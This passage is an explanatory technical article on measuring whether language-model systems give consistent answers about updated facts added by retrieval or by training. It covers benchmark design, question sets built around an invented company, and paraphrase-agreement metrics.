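# Measuring whether AI systems hold the same belief across contexts when facts are added by retrieval or by training

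## What it means for a system to hold one belief in different contexts

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, gets most of its information about the world from training. That information can become outdated after training ends, as when a company moves, a minister resigns or medical guidance changes. Developers have two main ways to add a missing fact. In memory-based integration, they put the fact in an external store, and software copies it into the model's input when a question seems to require it. In weight-based integration, they train the model further or edit its weights to store the fact in the model itself.

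Whether a fact is added by retrieval or by training, the system may give the new fact in answer to one question and the old fact in answer to the next. Cross-context consistency is the degree to which a system's answers and actions express the same belief when the wording, the surrounding text or the task changes. Researchers measure it by asking many questions that involve one fact and comparing the answers. Most of the direct experiments date from 2025 and 2026 and used open models smaller than the best current ones, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to the best models.

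### Where a fact can sit

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that turn input text into a prediction of the next word. The prompt is the text the model receives when it has to answer, including the user's question and any instructions and documents that the surrounding software adds. The context window is the prompt's maximum length. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares the context window to working memory, the weights to long-term knowledge that only further training can change, and external storage to a notebook.

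Retrieval means searching a store of documents and putting the results into the prompt. The retriever selects the documents, and the generator is the language model that answers from them. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) traces this combination, called retrieval-augmented generation, to 2020 work by Lewis and colleagues.

Developers can add facts by changing a model's weights in several ways. Fine-tuning is further training on a fairly small set of chosen examples. Continued pretraining resumes the model's original training, in which it learns to predict the next word of ordinary text, on new documents. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the computation needed for both. The developer leaves an original weight matrix W fixed and trains only a small correction, so the model uses W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. In knowledge editing, researchers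 calculate a change to selected weights that is intended to alter one fact and leave the others unchanged.

### One fact, two routes

Suppose Korvane, an invented company, has moved its head office from Brennick to Tallis. Tallis is in Ostria and Brennick is in another country, and the system already has both facts. The model's training ended before the move. Korvane now publishes a one-page notice.

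Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, describe a typical memory route. They built Digital Andy, a system that answers questions about the philosophy of Andy Clark (the third author) from 58 of his publications. They split the texts into 7,931 paragraphs and, separately, into 1,086 longer sections. A second model turned each piece into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They stored the pieces and their embeddings in a database. When a user types a question, the software computes its embedding, finds the pieces with the closest embeddings (20 paragraphs or 5 sections) and pastes them into a prompt with an instruction to use them. The generator, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, then answers without any change to its weights.

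The same process would apply to Korvane's notice. The notice becomes a passage with an embedding, and the embedding of "Where is Korvane's head office?" is close to it, so the generator receives the sentence about Tallis along with the question. If the retriever returns some other passage, the generator can rely only on its weights, which make Brennick the more likely answer.

To add the fact by training, the developer turns the notice into training text, often in many rewritten versions. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word of that text. After "Korvane has its head office in", it may at first give Brennick a probability of 0.9 and Tallis almost 0. The training program computes a loss, −log p(Tallis), which is large when the probability of Tallis is small, and adjusts the trainable weights slightly to lower it. After enough steps, Tallis becomes the most probable next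 word. The developer can then discard the notice, because later questions reach the model without it. But this procedure only trains the model to predict the right next word in texts like the training texts, so it does not guarantee that the model will give the same city when the fact comes up in another form.

So one correct answer establishes little on either route. An evaluator needs several kinds of test about the same move.

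| Test | Example | Answer that fits the move |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Which city is home to Korvane's headquarters?" | Tallis |
| Implication question | "In which country does Korvane have its head office?" | Ostria |
| Preserved fact | "Who founded Korvane?" | The same name as before the move |
| Conflicting old document | The prompt includes a brochure from before the move that gives Brennick | Tallis, perhaps with a remark that the brochure is out of date |

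"Brennick" is a stale answer to a question about where the head office is now, because it gives the old fact after the system has received the new one. It is the correct answer to "Where was the head office before the move?" The founder question tests for the opposite error, in which an update meant for one fact also changes related facts.

### Accuracy, repeatability and faithfulness

A system's answers can be consistent with one another without being accurate. A model that never received Korvane's notice may answer "Brennick" to every rewording of the question, name Brennick's country and address letters there. It would score 100% on paraphrase agreement, the share of pairs of equivalent questions that receive the same answer, despite being wrong every time.

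A developer who sends one prompt a hundred times and gets "Tallis" a hundred times has measured repeatability. Most models generate text partly at random, and with that randomness switched off, nearly any of them would repeat the same answer. The result doesn't show whether the model would still answer "Tallis" if the prompt were reworded.

An answer is faithful if the given document supports it. A generator that receives the old brochure and answers "Brennick" is faithful to the brochure, but its answer is stale. Several benchmarks for retrieval systems score faithfulness, but Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that these benchmarks mostly use a fixed collection of documents, in which no fact changes.

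A consistent system can still change its answer when it gets new evidence. If Korvane announces another move next year, the system should stop giving Tallis as the location of its head office. Rewording the question adds no evidence about where the head office is now, so the answer should stay the same. A dated notice of a later move is strong evidence. An undated brochure is somewhere between the two, and the evaluator has to decide beforehand which answer it warrants.

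### Whether a note can be a belief

Some readers will object to calling a database entry a "belief". Philosophers have already had much the same argument about whether what a person writes in a notebook can count as one of their beliefs.

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and goes there. Inga clearly believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because "what makes some information count as a belief is the role it plays," and the entry plays the same role for him as memory does for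 her. Together with his wish to see the exhibition, it explains where he walks. One could object that Otto believes only that the notebook contains the address. They reply that this adds a needless step to every explanation of what Otto does.

They add Twin Otto, who matches Otto exactly from the skin inward but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, so he walks there. On their view, the two men have different beliefs even though their brains are identical.

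Otto's notebook entries count as beliefs because he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, can access it easily, and automatically accepts what he reads there. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether he must also have consciously endorsed an entry in the past. The more often a person acts without checking the notebook, the weaker the case for calling its entries beliefs.

In the main objection, *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy". They argue that Otto's close connection to his notebook does not make it part of his mind, any more than the neurons that drive a muscle are part of the muscle. In their view, whether a process is cognitive depends on its nature, and they propose that cognitive processes must involve nonderived content. Ink on a page means 53rd Street because people share a convention for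 reading it, but they hold that a thought's meaning does not depend on such a convention. They concede that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive, and rely on evidence that brains process information differently from tools. Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, and Piredda (2017) also defends the extended mind in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*.

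Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy does not resemble Otto. The deciding reason is agency, though the three of them do not all give it the same weight. Otto opens his notebook himself, whereas in Digital Andy an outside application fetches the passages and hands them to the model. This difference largely disappears in newer systems, where the model calls for a search when it needs one. Smart and colleagues also consider redundancy. GPT-3.5 had evidently been trained on Clark's work and could answer some questions without the database, while Otto presumably does not remember the address in his notebook. They judge this redundancy harmless provided that the retrieved text shapes the answers. *The Library Theorem* (2026) makes a similar condition explicit, stating that a model that already has an answer and bypasses the store does not form an extended system with it. Korvane is a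 harder case than Digital Andy because its two copies disagree.

It is also disputed whether a model believes the facts it is trained on. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models have beliefs at all. They examine both the models' internal representations and their dispositions to act.

### Testing the whole system

An evaluator can leave these questions open. The objection to Clark and Chalmers concerns what Otto's notebook is, but it doesn't dispute where he walks, and tests of consistency depend only on his behavior. For measurement, a belief is therefore a disposition of the whole system to answer and act as if a statement were true, and the word implies nothing about consciousness. The whole system includes the weights, the instructions, the retriever, the store and the software that joins them. Smart and colleagues similarly suggest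 that anyone who dislikes calling retrieval a cognitive process can call it a computational one without changing the analysis.

On this definition, the same model with a different store is a different system, just as Otto and Twin Otto differ, so questioning the model with its store switched off tests a different system. A system can also have a disposition in some settings but not others. For example, a system might retrieve Korvane's notice whenever a user asks a question, but draft a letter to the company without searching and address it to Brennick. An evaluator can then report that the system has the new belief when it answers questions but lacks it when it drafts the letter.

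Clark and Chalmers's conditions can be measured by counting, for example, how often the system consults the store when it should and how often the generator follows what the store returns. For ease of access, *Memory in the Loop* (2026) gives times of about 100 microseconds to reach a store inside the agent's own process and about 110 milliseconds to reach one across a network. It argues that a store can serve as working memory only if reading it is fast compared with a step of reasoning. That seems too strict here, since a slow system that reliably answers "Tallis" still has the disposition.

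Whole-system scores do not identify which part of the system is at fault when answers disagree. They also do not measure how firmly the system holds a belief under argument, which requires separate tests.

### Why deployed assistants mostly use stores

ChatGPT's memory is a familiar example, and OpenAI's 2026 announcement *Dreaming* describes how it has changed. From April 2024, ChatGPT kept saved memories, which were notes it wrote during a chat, typically on a strong cue such as a request to remember something. In April 2025, OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that goes through past chats and composes memories from them. The 2026 version also revises memories as time passes, so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one. Without such revision, ChatGPT might keep suggesting takeaway food in Singapore to a user who had flown home. OpenAI's score for factual recall rose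 from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

A single detail can have many copies. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, users who want to remove a detail must delete both the saved memory and the chat in which they first mentioned it, then check the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps.

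Developers put up with this mainly because facts in a store are accessible. As *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) explains, a developer can correct or delete a single entry, and the store can grow without a larger model. Once training has spread a fact across the weights, the fact is hard to trace to its source or remove, and repeated updates risk catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge and skills. Ding and colleagues observe that a weight matrix has no equivalent to deleting a database row. They report the same kind of forgetting when researchers edit many facts at once. LoRA limits the damage because a developer can keep a bad update in a separate module.

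A fact that training has properly stored in a model's weights needs no search, takes up no room in the prompt, and may carry over to situations unlike the training text. Training therefore suits knowledge that is stable and in constant use.

Stores fail differently. As a store fills up, an old entry can fall in the retriever's ranking until it is no longer returned, even though nobody deleted it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes external memory as changing the model's task from recalling a fact to recognising it in the supplied text, which doesn't help if the retriever supplies the wrong text. Out-of-date entries are a more pressing problem for consistency. Du warns that recalling a stale fact can be worse than recalling nothing. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yadav in which standard retrieval returned stale facts 15 to 40 percent of the time when the underlying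 knowledge was changing. They add that correcting an entry seldom corrects the summaries that software has already made from it.

Practical systems increasingly combine stores with weight updates, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists which copy should prevail in a conflict as an unsettled design choice. Even a plain retrieval system faces that choice, because its generator's weights already contain knowledge. After the move, Korvane's store has Tallis and the weights have Brennick, so the city the user is given may depend on how the user asks.

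## Choosing the facts and writing the questions

To find out whether a system's answer depends on how the user asks, an evaluator needs facts with definite old and new answers, and has to know what the model would have answered before the update. Researchers invent such facts, collect real changes from after the model's training cutoff (the date its training data ends), or replace something the model knows with something false.

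### Three sources of facts

Invented facts give the most control over what the model already knows. For *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues wrote 247 of them to use in experiments on small open models. One concerns Zorvathine, a metal that melts when it cools below −10 °C. No earlier text mentions Zorvathine, so a model that describes it correctly almost certainly learned about it in the experiment. *FictionalQA* (2025) uses whole invented documents with trivia-style questions, and avoids science fiction and fantasy.

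But if Korvane is invented, the model has no earlier belief about the Brennick office, so an evaluator can't test whether it still gives the old answer. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on the biographies of 25,000 invented people, covering the years 2000 to 2024. They could then either overwrite a value the model had learned, such as a person's employer, or add a new person. An evaluator who starts from an already trained model would have to train it on the Brennick office first and add the move afterwards, and a belief added that way is probably weaker than one learned from thousands of mentions in ordinary text.

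Real changes don't have this problem, because the old belief is genuine and the consequences of the change are consistent with each other. But the evaluator can't control which models have already learned of the change. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, point out that such tests expire quickly because newer models have already learned, for example, that Rishi Sunak became British prime minister. A model's published cutoff is not a reliable guide to how it will answer, either. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark built from Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, tested 16 models on places whose change they had learned. When the prompt gave no date, 12 of them still gave only the old answer 89 to 100 percent of the time. It is safer to ask both with and without naming the reform, because a plain question makes such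 a model look ignorant of the reform, while a question that names it overstates how often a user typing an old address would get the new answer.

False replacements are available at any time and for any model. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) used them to test models with different cutoffs on the same facts. CounterFact, an older and widely used dataset, consists of them because unedited models often already gave high scores to the correct answers in its predecessor, zsRE, according to *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025).

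The drawback of editing well-known facts is that they are tied to many others. If an edit moves the United Kingdom to Oceania, a question about the favourites for the European football championship no longer has a clear answer. Zheng and colleagues counted how often the subject and original object of each edited fact appear together on Wikipedia. In MQuAKE-CF, a set of false replacements, 38% of the pairs shared at least 1,000 articles. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on false replacements for such pairs, it answered only 17.86% of questions about related facts correctly. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes how this can happen. Told that Japan's official language is Swedish, a model recalled the new fact while reasoning, labelled it fictional and went back to what it had learned before. This counts as a failed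 update, even though the model was right to doubt the claim.

Zheng and colleagues compromised by inventing events for 2030 to 2035, such as typhoons and football tournaments, and setting them in real countries. They corrected about 35% of the entities by hand to keep the events consistent with one another. Only 0.39% of their pairs share 1,000 articles. Real changes are still the best material for studying stale answers, because an invented event often doesn't replace an earlier fact.

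### Extracting changes from Wikidata

Many collections of real changes come from Wikidata, a free database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Norway, capital, Oslo). *TemporalWiki* (2022) compared successive snapshots of it to find what had changed, and *WikiFactDiff* (2024) labelled each triple new, obsolete or static. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, automated the work. Their benchmark WikiBigEdit, which they used to compare retrieval with training, has 506,035 question-answer pairs from eight intervals between February and July 2024. They built it in seven steps:

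1. They compare two successive snapshots. Triples that stay the same form the unchanged set, and triples that are new or have a new object form the changed set.
2. They discard circular triples, names in non-Roman characters, single characters and overly long phrases. They also discard any subject and relation with several objects, because a person with two citizenships gives a question two right answers.
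3. They pair each changed triple with one that has a similar subject and relation but a different object. This second triple supplies a preserved fact.
4. They look for changed triples that link up. From (podcast, named after, iPod) and (iPod, manufacturer, Apple) they get a two-step question whose answer is Apple. Only about 3.9% of the changed triples can be combined like this.
5. A language model turns the triples into questions, leaving the middle term out of the two-step ones.
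6. A language model rewords each question twice, once plainly and once in the voice of a character such as a detective or a pirate. A filter then checks that the subject, relation and object have survived.
7. A last filter checks that each question contains its subject and relation without giving away the answer, and that the answer contains the right object.

These filters check form, but a Wikidata entry can change when nothing in the world has. *MQuAKE* (2023) compared snapshots from April 2021 and April 2023 and found that most differences came from reclassification. For example, the *Encyclopédie* changed from "encyclopedia" to "written work". *MQuAKE* therefore used six hand-picked relations, such as head of government, where a new entry probably reflected a real event. WikiBigEdit has the same problem. Its sample questions include which continent Krasnodar is part of and who Omar Khayyám's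 doctoral advisor was. Neither answer changed in 2024, so presumably an editor filled in or altered an entry.

Such items can still test whether a model learns something it didn't know, but not whether it drops an outdated belief. Testing that requires triples that had an earlier object and whose change is dated after the cutoff. This requirement greatly shrinks the dataset, since only 10,409 of WikiBigEdit's pairs come with date information. It is also worth reading a sample by hand, because some questions may not make sense. Thede and colleagues' instructions for writing two-step questions include an example question about who owns "the instance of Intelligent Land Investments", with the answer "entrepreneur".

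### Four levels of plausibility

AI systems accept some new facts much more easily than others, whatever the source. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) sorted 24 statements into four levels by how hard they expected it would be to implant each one.

| Level | What defines it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After cutoff | Nothing in the training data contradicts it | The uprising against Assad in December 2024 failed |
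| Before cutoff | It contradicts reports in the training data but is conceivable | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle | A technical falsehood that sounds right until someone examines it | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | It contradicts basic science or history | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

Korvane's move belongs to the first level. An evaluator should report a separate score for each level, because the same score means different things at different levels. At the after-cutoff level, a high score may have little to do with the update, because the original model often agrees with the statement already. Slocum and colleagues had chosen surprising events, such as the fall of Assad's government, so the false version, in which nothing happened, seemed more likely. Refusals also distort the scores. When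 asked open questions about these events, the original model declined to answer half the time, saying that the event came after its cutoff, and the trained model declined 20 percent of the time. Slocum and colleagues scored only the answers they got, so the two models' scores are based on different sets of questions.

At the egregious level, by contrast, the score mostly shows whether the model can be brought to accept something absurd. Success varied greatly between levels, so an average over all the facts depends on how many come from each level. For example, a method that scores 90% on after-cutoff facts and 30% on egregious ones would average 60% with equal numbers of each, but 45% with three egregious facts for every after-cutoff one. Nine of Slocum and colleagues' 24 facts are egregious.

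Sorting facts by judgement is rough, and they tried two ways of measuring plausibility in advance. Asking the original model to rate each statement from 1 to 10 predicted the success of training only weakly. A better predictor was the average log probability that the original model assigned to the false option in questions with one true and one false option. This accounted for about 60 percent of the variation between facts on most of their tests. An evaluator can run the same calculation before training.

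### A question set for Korvane

O'Neill and colleagues ask five types of question about each fact: recall, paraphrase, application, composition with other knowledge, and counterfactual questions, which set the fact against what the model would otherwise expect. Slocum and colleagues add practical tasks where the fact matters only indirectly. For example, after planting the false belief that cakes bake at 450 °F, they asked the model for smart oven code. The set below adapts both designs to a replaced fact. It assumes the model also knows that Brennick is in Velland, that Velland uses the mark and Ostria the crown, and that Korvane's only factory is in Brennick and stays there.

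| Type | Question or task | Correct | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | In which city is Korvane's head office? | Tallis | Brennick |
| Rewording | What city does Korvane have its head office in? | Tallis | Brennick |
| Rewording, as an unfinished sentence | The city where Korvane has its head office is | Tallis | Brennick |
| Implication, one known fact | Are Korvane's head office and factory in the same city? | No | Yes |
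| Implication, two known facts | What is the local currency at Korvane's head office? | Crown | Mark |
| Applied task | Plan a train journey to a meeting at Korvane's head office. | The route ends in Tallis | The route ends in Brennick |
| Preserved fact, same company | In which city is Korvane's factory? | Brennick | Tallis |
| Preserved fact, other company | In which city is the head office of Dorrin Mills, a Brennick firm? | Brennick | Tallis |
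| Earlier date | In which city was Korvane's head office a year before the move? | Brennick | Tallis |

A model that has only learned to say "Tallis" whenever Korvane comes up would get the first three rows right but fail the factory question. Questions about an earlier date test whether the model has updated its current belief without losing what was true before. When a question names a year, Zhao and Zhu accept any value the person held in that year. Otherwise, they expect the latest one.

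Evaluators need to grade answers by two standards, one strict and one lenient. O'Neill and colleagues ask whether a vessel made of Zorvathine would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under strict grading, only the requested conclusion counts, which is that the vessel would melt. Lenient grading also accepts a bare statement that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C. The difference between the two scores measures how often a model can state a fact without using it. If the model answers the currency question with "Korvane's head office is in Tallis", it passes only the lenient standard. Evaluators should also count stale answers, such as "Brennick", separately from other mistakes, such as "I don't know", because they have different causes.

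### Checking the questions before use

Two wordings are equivalent if they have the same correct answer however the facts turn out. "Where is Korvane based?" fails this test because someone could fairly answer with the country or the factory town. "Where did Korvane move its head office?" also fails because it reveals to the model that a move took place. A simple check is to give a person, or a second model, the new notice with every wording and then the old brochure with every wording. All the answers should be Tallis in the first round and Brennick in the second, and any wording that gets a different answer needs rewriting. Published sets need this check too, since ParaRel, an older collection of reworded prompts, has faulty templates.

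Most obviously, a question can give away its own answer. For example, "Which Ostrian city is home to Korvane's head office?" rules out Brennick. An earlier question in the same conversation can also reveal the answer, so each item should start a new conversation. Training text can also leak the answer if it includes the test questions or close copies of them. O'Neill and colleagues had a language model write the training examples and the test questions in separate calls. Zheng and colleagues used fixed templates for the training questions, had people rewrite the test questions, and tested relations that the training questions had not covered.

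A new fact added for one item can also make another item's answer wrong. *DeepEdit* (2024) examined a sample of 3,000 items from MQuAKE and found 998 answers that were wrong for this reason. If another item in the Korvane study moved Tallis to a different country, "crown" would no longer be the right answer for any system that held both facts. Before the study begins, researchers have to work out every answer again, assuming all the new facts are true.

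Multiple-choice questions also need plausible wrong options, or distractors. If the other choices for Korvane's head office are a river and a film star, the model can pick Tallis without knowing anything about the company. The options should all be cities of similar size and fame, and they should include Brennick so that the evaluator can see when the model gives the outdated answer. To check for other clues, the evaluator can remove Korvane's name from the question, shuffle the options and ask the original model to choose. If it still favours Tallis, it is relying on something other than the fact.

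### The floor and the ceiling

Before any methods are compared, the original model answers every question twice, once without the new fact and once with the correct fact in its prompt. The first run gives the no-update floor and the second gives the fact-in-prompt ceiling. O'Neill and colleagues measured a floor of 4% and a ceiling of 91% under lenient grading, so the model could answer nearly all their questions with the fact but not without it.

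Without these two numbers a score is hard to read. The share of the possible improvement that a system achieves is

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

On O'Neill and colleagues' scale, which has a floor of 4% and a ceiling of 91%, a system that scores 60% has made 56/87, or about 64%, of the possible improvement. If the floor were 45%, the same score would be only 15/46, or about 33%. The evaluator should run both checks before seeing any results, because removing awkward items afterwards can bias the comparison towards retrieval or training.

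A high floor on a single item means the original model already knows the fact, can guess it, or finds it in the question. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *In-Cell Learning* how prior knowledge can hide the effect of training. They trained a model on eight Python libraries, one at a time. Accuracy rose by 10.7 points wherever the model had started below 28%, but by only 2.7 points on the one library where it had started at 31.1%, although the training loss fell normally there too. One library is weak evidence for such a sharp threshold, but the result shows why evaluators need to know the floor before they conclude from a small gain that a method failed.

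Evaluators usually drop questions that the model already answers correctly. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports accuracy only on questions that the model had failed before editing. When comparing several models, evaluators should use only the questions that all of them failed, so that every model gets the same test. They should also run the original model again on the remaining questions, because its answers vary from run to run and it will get some right without any update.

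A low floor shows that the model does not produce the new answer, but not what it believes instead. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) notes that the "old" fact listed in a dataset does not always match what the model held before editing. If the original model places Korvane in some third city, that city is the stale answer to look for, even if the dataset lists a different one.

A low ceiling means that the model fails even when the fact is in the prompt. Often the item is at fault because the question is ambiguous, the answer key is wrong, the grader rejects a correct phrasing, or the model lacks a supporting fact. A model that has never learned that Tallis is in Ostria will miss the currency question however well it has learned about the move. MQuAKE removed chains that contained a fact its test model could not recall. The evaluator can check whether a supporting fact is missing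 by adding it to the prompt as well. If the answer is still wrong, the wording or the key should be rechecked.

A model can fail a sound question even when it has the relevant facts. On Zheng and colleagues' future events, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 17.09% accuracy across several retrieval methods, mainly because it declined to answer 72.53% of the time even with the relevant facts present. Conflict with earlier knowledge also lowers scores. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that models without extra training scored between 60 and 75% when the prompt added new information, but close to the 50% baseline when it contradicted what they knew. Rewriting the questions would not fix either problem, and deleting them would remove the cases where a system with a store is likely to fail. These questions should stay in the set, with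 their ceiling reported beside the score.

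## Scoring agreement across paraphrases

Evaluators usually score a system's agreement across rewordings of a question by comparing its answers in pairs. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced this method in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* with ParaRel, a set of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations such as place of birth and manufacturer. They tested BERT and similar models, which fill in a blank in a sentence. A consistent model would name the same television network after "Homeland premiered on" and after "Homeland originally aired on".

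### Pairwise and strict scores

For n wordings of one question, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and

paraphrase agreement = (pairs with the same answer) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Suppose a system answers five wordings of the Korvane question with "Tallis" three times and "Brennick" twice. The five answers make 10 pairs. The three "Tallis" answers make 3 agreeing pairs and the two "Brennick" answers make 1, so the agreement score is 4/10, or 0.4. Even one "Brennick" among the five answers would lower the score from 1 to 0.6. The score doesn't depend on which answer is right, so two "Tallis" and three "Brennick" answers would also give 0.4.

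The stricter measure counts a fact only if the system answers every wording correctly. Korvane fails it with one "Brennick" or with five.

Evaluators should state how many wordings they used, because the strict score depends heavily on that number. If a system has an independent 90% chance of answering each wording correctly, it gets all of five wordings right 59% of the time but all of ten only 35% of the time. Its expected pairwise agreement is the same in both cases. The number of different answers to each question also depends on the number of wordings, since extra wordings can raise it but never lower it. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used six wordings of each multiple-choice question and found that few questions drew more than two different answers.

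It is also best to calculate agreement for each fact and then average over the facts. ParaRel has 2 to 20 patterns per relation, which means 1 to 190 pairs per fact. If all the pairs were pooled, the relations with the most patterns would largely determine the result.

The early results were poor, even though Elazar and colleagues let the models choose only from a list of possible answers for each relation. BERT-large, the most consistent model, gave the same answer for 61.1% of paraphrase pairs. It answered correctly on the standard wording for 48.1% of facts, and on every wording for 29.5%. Agreement was 92% for capital cities but 44% for ownership. When asked in three ways where the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw was born, the model chose Amsterdam, Madagascar and Luxembourg. Researchers still use the two scores, though these models are outdated.

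ParaRel's patterns are also rather similar to one another. Yang, He and colleagues (2024), in *UniArk*, criticised the set as small and limited in vocabulary. They used GPT-3.5 to write a larger one, ParaTrex, with 1,526 patterns for 40 relations, and deliberately included some patterns of at most seven words and others of more than fifteen.

### Why agreement needs accuracy beside it

Elazar and colleagues included a dummy model that always gave the most common answer for each relation. It scored 100% on consistency and 23.1% on accuracy.

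A less obvious problem is that agreement tends to rise with accuracy even when nothing else changes. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, worked this out in order to compare the mistakes that people and image-recognition programs make. Their formula applies equally well to two wordings. If a system answers the first wording correctly with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, and its errors on the two are independent, then

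expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

The first term is the chance that both answers are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong. Two wrong answers always match here because the formula allows only one wrong answer, such as "Brennick". If accuracy is 80% on each wording, expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. But agreement can vary widely at the same accuracy, as the figures for 100 facts show.

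| Where the errors fall | Both right | Both wrong | One right | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the same 20 facts | 80 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Independently | 64 | 4 | 32 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Never on the same fact | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a system's answers depend on how a question is worded. Suppose two systems are asked about 100 changed facts in two wordings, and both score 80% on each wording. The first gets the same 20 facts wrong in both wordings, so it has taken in 80 of the changes and missed 20, and its answers don't depend on the wording. The second system's errors on one wording are independent of its errors on the other, so it is much less predictable.

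The last column is Cohen's kappa, which Geirhos and colleagues use to remove the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Correcting for chance agreement matters when comparing two ways of adding facts. If one method reaches 80% accuracy and the other 95%, and errors are independent across paraphrases, agreement will be 0.68 for the first and about 0.91 for the second. The second method would look far more consistent, even though κ would be 0 for both.

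*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) describes two weaknesses of kappa. It is undefined when both accuracies are perfect, because the formula divides by zero, and it can't be high when the two accuracies are far apart. If a system gets 95% of ordinary questions right but only 60% of unfinished sentences, agreement can't exceed 0.65 and kappa can't exceed about 0.15. An evaluator should therefore also report accuracy for each wording. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) extends kappa to use the probabilities that models assign to their answers, which distinguishes a narrow preference for "Tallis" from near certainty.

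Researchers disagree about how closely accuracy and consistency are correlated. Elazar and colleagues found strong correlations, from 0.67 to 0.82, although the chance formula predicts some correlation anyway. Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, found almost none. The difference may be due to their use of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, because a model that repeats the same misconception every time is consistent but wrong.

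### Subtracting ordinary variation

A model that answers "Tallis" to one wording and "Brennick" to another might also have given both answers, through random variation, if asked the first wording twice. Greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next word, removes most of this variation but not all. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites several 2025 studies in which identical requests led to different outputs even with greedy decoding, and on hosted services whose settings should have prevented this.

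Greedy decoding can also make a system look more consistent than its users will find it. When Raj and colleagues switched GPT-3 from greedy decoding to random sampling, the share of answer pairs in which one answer implied the other fell from 42.5% to 32.0%. If users get sampled answers, the evaluator should test sampled answers too.

The remedy is to run every wording several times and calculate two numbers. Repeat agreement is the chance that two runs of the same wording give the same answer. Cross-wording agreement is the chance that runs of two different wordings do. Then

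effect of wording = repeat agreement − cross-wording agreement.

Two hypothetical systems both answer "Tallis" 60% of the time over the five Korvane wordings, and "Brennick" otherwise. The first has a 60% chance of answering "Tallis" on every run, whatever the wording. Its repeat agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and its cross-wording agreement is also 0.52, so the effect of wording is zero. The second always answers "Tallis" to three of the wordings and "Brennick" to the other two. Its repeat agreement is 1 and its cross-wording agreement is 0.4, so the effect of wording is 0.6. With only one run per wording, the evaluator would have only the cross-wording scores, expected to be 0.52 and 0.4, and could easily mistake random variation between runs for sensitivity to wording, or the reverse. The results should include both cross-wording agreement and the effect of wording, because the first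 system is no more dependable for its users than the second, even though wording has no effect on it.

Evaluators need a similar baseline when they change more than the wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer to 14.9% of them. This does not by itself show gender bias, because 14.1% of the answers changed when they only reworded one sentence. Likewise, an evaluator who adds an old brochure to the Korvane prompt has to know how often the answer changes without it. To check whether a difference could be luck, Yang, Levy and colleagues draw 1,000 random samples of the prompts, with replacement, and compare the two rates in each sample. When a test includes several paraphrases of each fact, it is better to sample facts and keep each one's paraphrases together, because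 the answers about one fact are not independent of each other.

### Deciding whether two answers match

Exact matching is enough when the answer is a short name from a known list and the software ignores capitals and punctuation. It takes little compute and anyone can repeat it. But it counts "Tallis" and "The office is now in Tallis" as a disagreement, so a consistent model can look inconsistent.

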